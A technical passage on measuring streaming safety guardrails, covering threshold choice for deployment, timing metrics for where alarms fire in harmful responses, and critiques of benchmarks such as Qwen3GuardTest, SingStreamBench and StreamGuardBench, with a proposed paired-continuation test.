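The usual threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning for a live service. Suppose a guardrail's scores are accurate probabilities on FineHarm, where 44% of responses are harmful. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful in the live service, and the harmful and safe ones otherwise resemble those in the dataset, a response that scores 0.5 has about a 0.13% chance of being harmful, so the operator would be stopping responses that are almost certainly safe.

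A better approach is to compare the harm of exposed text, *H*, with the harm of a wrong stop, *W*. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

*H* / *W* > additional wrong stops / additional harmful responses caught.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream with false-alarm budgets of 1% and 5%. If their results held for a million responses, 1,000 of them unsafe, the 5% budget would catch 237 more unsafe responses than the 1% budget and wrongly stop about 40,000 more safe ones, or 169 wrong stops for each extra catch. The 5% budget is the right choice only if showing a user a harmful response is at least 169 times as bad as stopping a safe one. On ordinary traffic the guardrail would raise fewer false alarms, so the ratio could be far lower.

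Li and colleagues give a content filter for children and a customer-service chatbot as examples of services that should make this choice differently. Suppose the company behind a children's homework helper considers an exposed harmful response 500 times as bad as a wrong stop. With the figures above, it should choose the 5% budget. It should also use a small *k* and a sentence buffer, because a single sentence can upset a child, and a child loses little by asking again after a wrong stop. De Negri and colleagues suggest that for harmful content an operator may prefer to fix the share of missed failures instead of the share of false alarms. The homework helper could, for example, let 5% of harmful responses through and accept whatever false alarm rate results.

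Late stops matter less for a furniture shop's chatbot. Its worst likely output is a rude or embarrassing sentence, while a wrong stop may leave a customer without an answer about a refund. The shop might set the ratio at 50. Harmful responses are probably rarer too, and if one in 10,000 is harmful, each extra catch brings about 1,700 wrong stops. The shop should therefore keep the 1% budget or a stricter one, use a larger *k*, and have a second model confirm each alarm while the chatbot pauses.

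Both operators need to measure false alarms on their own conversations, which takes more data than most published tests use. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, an operator would have to run the guardrail on about 30,000 safe responses without an alarm.

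## Testing whether a guardrail stops at the right place

Besides a guardrail's false alarm rate, an operator needs to know where in a harmful response the alarm comes. Researchers measure this in several ways, and an alarm can succeed on one measure but fail on another.

### Three guardrails and five measures

Suppose the poaching response is 200 tokens long and gives its first harmful instruction in the third sentence, which runs from token 41 to token 60. Annotators mark that sentence as the first unsafe one. The common measures are:

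- On time, late or missed. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, and as late if it comes afterwards. They chose the end because a marked sentence typically opens with neutral words.
- Exact hit. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the share of responses in which the first flagged token falls inside the marked sentence.
- Detection within *k* sentences. Yu and colleagues give the share of unsafe responses that a guardrail flags in the first *k* sentences, counting from the start of the response wherever the harm begins.
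- Delay. Zibakhsh and colleagues report the median number of tokens from the onset to the alarm.
- Token-level AUC. The *SingProbe Technical Report* uses the probability that a random unsafe token scores higher than a random safe one.

The next table applies these measures to three guardrails that raise the alarm at different tokens. The onset is at token 41, and each guardrail gives every token a score of 0 before its alarm and 1 from the alarm onward.

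| Measure | Alarm at token 1 | Alarm at token 50 | Alarm at token 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, late or missed | on time | on time | late |
| Exact hit | no | yes | no |
| Within two sentences | yes | no | no |
| Delay in tokens | −40 | 9 | 34 |
| Token-level AUC | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Only the guardrail in the middle column stops where a boundary detector should. The on-time measure doesn't distinguish it from one that stops at the first word, and the one that stops at the first word scores higher on detection within two sentences. If a guardrail always waits for harm, the share of responses it flags within the first *k* sentences can't exceed the share in which harm begins within those sentences. For example, if 60% of a dataset's unsafe responses turn harmful in the first sentence, a guardrail that flags 75% of them within one sentence must have stopped at least 15% of them too early.

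The median delay leaves out missed responses, so it means little without the detection rate. A guardrail that catches only the 10 most blatant of 100 unsafe responses, each after 2 tokens, has a shorter median delay than one that catches 90 of them, each after 5 tokens.

A less obvious weakness of token-level AUC is that it can be high even when a guardrail's scores don't show where the harm begins. Suppose a guardrail gives every token in an unsafe response the same high score and every token in a safe response the same low score. If *f* is the share of safe tokens that come from the harmless parts of unsafe responses, its AUC is 1 − *f*/2, or 0.95 when *f* is 10%. A high AUC is therefore good evidence of accurate timing only if *f* is large.

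### The Qwen team's timing set

The most widely used timing test is part of Qwen3GuardTest, the Qwen team's public test data. It consists of the 813 unsafe responses in which annotators agreed on the first unsafe sentence. Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91% of them, that sentence is the first in the response.

A guardrail that always fires at the first token would therefore stop all of these responses on time, and its first flag would fall inside the marked sentence in 91% of them. Waiting for two flagged tokens in a row would hardly change this, since almost any sentence has at least two tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an exact hit rate of nearly 86.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, so a guardrail that ignores the text would score higher on the team's own measure.

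The F1 scores on this set are also less impressive than they look, because a guardrail that flagged every response would score 100. The set has no safe responses, so there can be no false alarms and precision is always 100%. F1 therefore depends only on the share of responses caught, *r*, and equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B catches 92.1%, which gives an F1 of 95.9.

Only about 73 of the 813 responses have a harmless first sentence, and only these can show whether a guardrail waits for harm. Two published figures allow a rough estimate of how often Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm too early on them. Kavumba and colleagues found that the 8B version stopped 89.9% of all responses on time in strict mode. If 86.0% were exact hits, the alarm came before the marked sentence in the other 3.9%, or about 32 responses. That would be more than four in ten of the 73. The two figures may come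 from different model sizes or modes, and the on-time rates for the other versions would put the share anywhere from a fifth to just over a half. Even a fifth would be a poor result for a guardrail whose training labels mark those openings as safe.

The Qwen team's other timing set has 569 samples in which the model's reasoning precedes its final response. The onset of unsafe content is harder to find in reasoning text because it is informal and loosely structured. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples. If those tokens are counted from the start of the text, a guardrail that always fires would score 100% on this set too. Counting from the onset would give the guardrail about six sentences, or three seconds of output at 40 tokens per second, which is a generous limit for a system meant to stop harmful text before users read it.

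A false alarm budget makes the set of 813 responses much more informative. An always-firing guardrail would flag every safe response, so no 5% budget would allow it. One that stopped a random 5% of responses at the first token would fit the budget but would catch only about 5% of the unsafe ones. Zibakhsh and colleagues set such budgets on separate safe responses and then counted exact hits:

| Guardrail | Exact hits, 5% budget | Exact hits, 1% budget |
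|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| ToRA | 75.6% | 50.2% |
| SingProbe | 61.5% | 37.0% |

With the stricter 1% budget, ToRA overtakes Qwen3Guard-Stream. Zibakhsh and colleagues suggest that the decision rules may explain part of the difference in timing, since Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flagged tokens in a row and ToRA needs one. One extra token is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points, though, and the higher threshold probably matters more. Qwen3Guard-Stream still caught 61.0% of the responses, but its first alarm fell outside the marked sentence in more than a quarter of those.

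Limiting false alarms doesn't make up for the test's lack of responses that become unsafe late. A guardrail could still pass by judging only the prompt and the first few words, as long as it didn't flag the safe responses used to set the threshold.

### SingStreamBench: harmless openings and safe counterparts

The Ant Group team built SingStreamBench to test whether a guardrail leaves harmless text unflagged and flags the response when the harm begins. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, FineHarm's word labels were too noisy for this, and single words often have no stable label. SingStreamBench instead records the start of the first sentence that makes the response unsafe.

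It has six tiers:

| Tier | Prompt | Response | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | original | ordinary mistakes |
| 1 | unsafe | safe refusal | reacting to the prompt |
| 2 | original | safe opening with a safe continuation | reacting to a harmless opening |
| 3 | original | background or disclaimer, then the unsafe response | reacting late because of the disclaimer |
| 4 | background text, then the original question | original unsafe response | confusion caused by a complex prompt |
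| 5 | one unsafe question and one to three safe ones | safe answers, then an unsafe one | confusion caused by a complex prompt and a long safe opening |

In one Tier 5 prompt, the user asks whether it is rude to correct people who call American sparkling wine champagne, and then asks about ransoming somebody. The advice on champagne is harmless, so a guardrail that stops the response there has reacted to the ransom question in the prompt.

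To build the benchmark, the team took prompts and responses from five public safety datasets and kept those for which Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 all confirmed the label. For each addition, such as a disclaimer or a refusal, the team picked one of these models at random as the writer. Kimi-K2.6 then judged increasingly long prefixes of every response to find the onset. The full benchmark has 2,428 samples, including a core set of 210 that people verified.

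A guardrail that always fires gives every token the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A guardrail that reads only the prompt does badly on Tier 1, and one that has learned to flag certain openings does badly on Tier 2. The long safe openings in Tiers 3 and 5 also raise *f*, the share of safe tokens that come from unsafe responses, so token-level AUC depends more on timing here than on most datasets.

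The core set would have only 35 samples per tier if divided evenly, and a 90% detection rate on 35 samples has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Tier 3 responses consist of a newly written disclaimer followed by an existing harmful response, so the style may change exactly where the harm begins. That could make the harm easier to detect than in a response that drifts gradually from safe to unsafe. Requiring all three judges to agree probably also removed many borderline responses.

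### StreamGuardBench: responses from the guarded model

Most safety datasets contain responses from older models. Li and colleagues, who developed Kelp, argue that such data can't show how much harm a guardrail would prevent on the model it guards. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, uses responses from ten open-weight models that were in wide use in 2025, five for text and five for text with images, with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in both groups. The models answered prompts from four safety datasets, producing 268,000 prompt-response pairs. The language model Kimi-K2 labelled most of the responses, judging each one as a whole. In a trial on WildGuard's test set, Kimi-K2 matched the human labels 97% of the time, compared with 91% for WildGuard's own classifier.

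The choice of which model writes the responses matters for training as well as testing. When Li and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on responses from the closely related Qwen3-14B, it did nearly as well as with Qwen3-8B's own responses. Training on responses from Llama 3.1 8B worked notably worse, especially when a flag at any token counted. An operator who tests a guardrail on another model's responses could therefore misjudge how it will perform.

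StreamGuardBench can't measure timing because it has no onset labels. Its streaming F1 counts a response as flagged if any token crosses the threshold, so an alarm at the last token scores the same as one at the onset. A guardrail can also get a respectable score by flagging every response. If *u* of *n* responses are unsafe, flagging all *n* gives an F1 of 2*u*/(*u* + *n*). The table compares this score with the published streaming scores of Kelp and of ShieldHead and DSA:RTB, which Li and colleagues rebuilt as baselines. DSA:RTB adds small trainable modules to every layer of the model that writes the response.

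| Test set | Unsafe responses | Flagging everything | DSA:RTB | ShieldHead | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 284 of 1,725 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 0.331 | 0.833 |
| S-Eval | 533 of 1,000 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.729 | 0.925 |
| MMSafetyBench | 110 of 200 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.802 |
| FigStep | 119 of 200 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.803 |

On three of the four sets, DSA:RTB's published score matches, to four decimal places, the score for flagging everything, so it almost certainly flagged every response. ShieldHead did nearly the same on the two image sets. Without the "flagging everything" column, a reader could mistake a useless guardrail with an F1 of 0.75 for a mediocre one. Kelp's lead on FigStep also looks smaller against a baseline of 0.746 instead of zero.

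Kelp also had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's training data, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were tested as released. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the same data, its streaming F1 on WildGuard rose from 0.560 to 0.888, above Kelp's 0.833, but Kelp still scored higher on S-Eval.

Li and colleagues also used Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each response. Only 1.25% of the samples had one among the first ten tokens, while 91% of the Qwen team's responses turn unsafe in the first sentence. Both figures can be right because a first sentence often runs to 20 tokens or more, and its harmful part may come at the end. The models also differ, and a recent chatbot may write a longer introduction before it says anything harmful. An operator therefore can't assume that harm starts at similar points in an old dataset and in new traffic.

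### Why one guardrail looks both early and late

*NExT-Guard* and Yu and colleagues seem to disagree about how early Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B raises alarms. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the researchers compared the positions of the first marked token and the first alarm, each as a share of the response's length. Alarms from Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B lay closer to the start than the first marked tokens did, while NExT-Guard's own alarms were distributed much like those tokens. *NExT-Guard* concludes that the other two guardrails stop too early. But in Yu and colleagues' tests on WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only 33.8% of unsafe responses in the first sentence and 67.3% within the first six, compared with 83.5% and 94.4% for SentGuard.

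Both results can hold for a single guardrail. Suppose 100 unsafe responses have 400 tokens each and turn harmful at token 100. A guardrail stops 70 of them at token 60 and never flags the other 30. Every alarm is 40 tokens early relative to the onset. If we instead count sentences from the start, at ten tokens each, the guardrail catches nothing in the first sentence and 70% of the responses within six, so it looks slow even though it stops most responses too early and misses the rest.

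The choice of responses adds to the contrast, because *NExT-Guard* picked ones whose harmful passages are easy to locate, and obvious wording may also trigger guardrails quickly. WildGuardTest seems to be much harder. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 76.5% of unsafe responses in the first sentence on Safe-RLHF, more than twice its rate on WildGuardTest, so a single figure for how early a guardrail fires cannot describe both datasets.

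Test results also depend on how the onset is defined. If a 20-token sentence first mentions something explicitly harmful at its fifteenth token, an alarm at the fourth token is an exact hit by the Qwen team's definition but eleven tokens early by *NExT-Guard*'s. The alarm would be acceptable to an operator with a sentence buffer, because the user never sees any of the sentence.

*NExT-Guard*'s evidence is also incomplete because it compares the distribution of alarms with the distribution of onsets, and the two can match even if every alarm is in the wrong place. If half the responses turn harmful 10% of the way through and half at 50%, a guardrail that raises its alarms at 50% in the first group and 10% in the second produces exactly the right distribution. Misses can also make alarms look too early. If Qwen3Guard-Stream mostly missed responses with late onsets, its remaining alarms would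 cluster near the beginning without being premature. Reporting the distance between alarm and onset for each response, with misses listed separately, would resolve both problems. The estimate from the Qwen team's own set also suggests that early alarms are common, so *NExT-Guard* is probably right that Qwen3Guard-Stream tends to stop too early.

### Rankings that reverse

The choice of benchmark can even change which guardrail comes out ahead. Zibakhsh and colleagues tested three guardrails for Qwen3-0.6B on both companies' data:

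| Test | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3GuardTest, unsafe responses caught with a 5% budget | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| SingStreamBench, response-level AUC | 92.8 | 94.5 | 98.6 |

ToRA beats SingProbe by 11.8 points on the first test and loses by 5.8 on the second, SingStreamBench. Each does better on the test whose makers influenced its training labels. ToRA learned its onsets from Qwen3Guard-Stream, and Kimi-K2.6 helped label both SingProbe's training data and SingStreamBench.

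The overlap that Zibakhsh and colleagues point to can't be the whole explanation, because response-level AUC doesn't use the onset labels. It compares the highest score in each response with the label for the complete response. Kimi-K2.6 could still have influenced the result through its vote on which responses to include.

The two tests also measure different abilities. Qwen3GuardTest has only unsafe responses, so the guardrail that catches more of them scores higher, subject to the false alarm budget. SingStreamBench also contains refusals and safe continuations, which the guardrail should not flag. SingProbe seems to be better at avoiding false alarms. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of the validation responses, it flagged 4.8% of a separate set of safe BeaverTails responses, compared with 8.3% for ToRA and 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SingProbe was therefore held to a stricter limit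 in practice, at least on data like BeaverTails. If the thresholds gave all three the same false alarm rate on BeaverTails, SingProbe's deficit on Qwen3GuardTest would be smaller, though it might not disappear.

The results don't support a general ranking of ToRA and SingProbe. That would require testing both at the same false alarm rate, on responses that neither company labelled.

### A better test

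The existing benchmarks already contain most of the parts of a good timing test. A team could combine them as follows:

1. Collect unsafe responses from the chatbot that the guardrail will protect. Choose them so that a third turn harmful in the first 50 tokens, a third between tokens 50 and 200, and a third later.
2. Have people mark the first unsafe sentence. If a judge model has to help, use one that had no part in labelling any tested guardrail's training data. Keep the responses on which annotators disagree and report them separately.
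3. Cut each response just before the marked sentence and have a model continue the same prefix safely. Each prefix then has one unsafe and one safe continuation.
4. Set every guardrail's threshold on a separate batch of such pairs, so that it flags at most 5% of the safe versions at any point. Report the false alarm rate on the test pairs too, since it may differ.
5. Count early alarms, exact hits, late alarms and misses separately for each third of the responses. Include a guardrail that always fires and one that sees only the prompt.

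The pairs in step 3 remove the advantage of firing early. Up to the cut, the guardrail reads the same text in both versions, so it raises an early alarm in both or in neither. Let *e* be the share of pairs with an early alarm, *d* the share in which the guardrail first flags the unsafe version after the cut, and *m* the share in which it first flags the safe version after the cut. Then

unsafe responses caught − safe responses flagged = (*e* + *d*) − (*e* + *m*) = *d* − *m*.

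The score is the percentage of unsafe versions caught minus the percentage of safe versions flagged. An alarm before the cut counts equally in both versions of a pair, so it cancels out, and a guardrail that always fires scores zero. Suppose guardrail A fires early in 40% of pairs and then catches another 50% of the unsafe versions, while guardrail B fires early in 5% and then catches another 75%. Both wrongly flag 2% of the safe versions after the cut. On a test with only unsafe responses, A looks better because it catches 90% and B catches 80%. On the pairs, A also flags 42% of the safe versions and B flags only 7%, so A scores 48 points and B scores 73.

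The test needs about 140 pairs in each third, or 420 in all, to measure a detection rate near 90% to within five points. At five minutes per response, two annotators would need a combined 70 hours or so to mark the unsafe versions, plus some time to check that the safe continuations are safe.

The pairs would be unfair to a forecasting guardrail such as StreamGuard, because every prefix in them ends safely half the time, regardless of how the chatbot would actually continue it. Such a guardrail also needs a test on continuations sampled from the chatbot.
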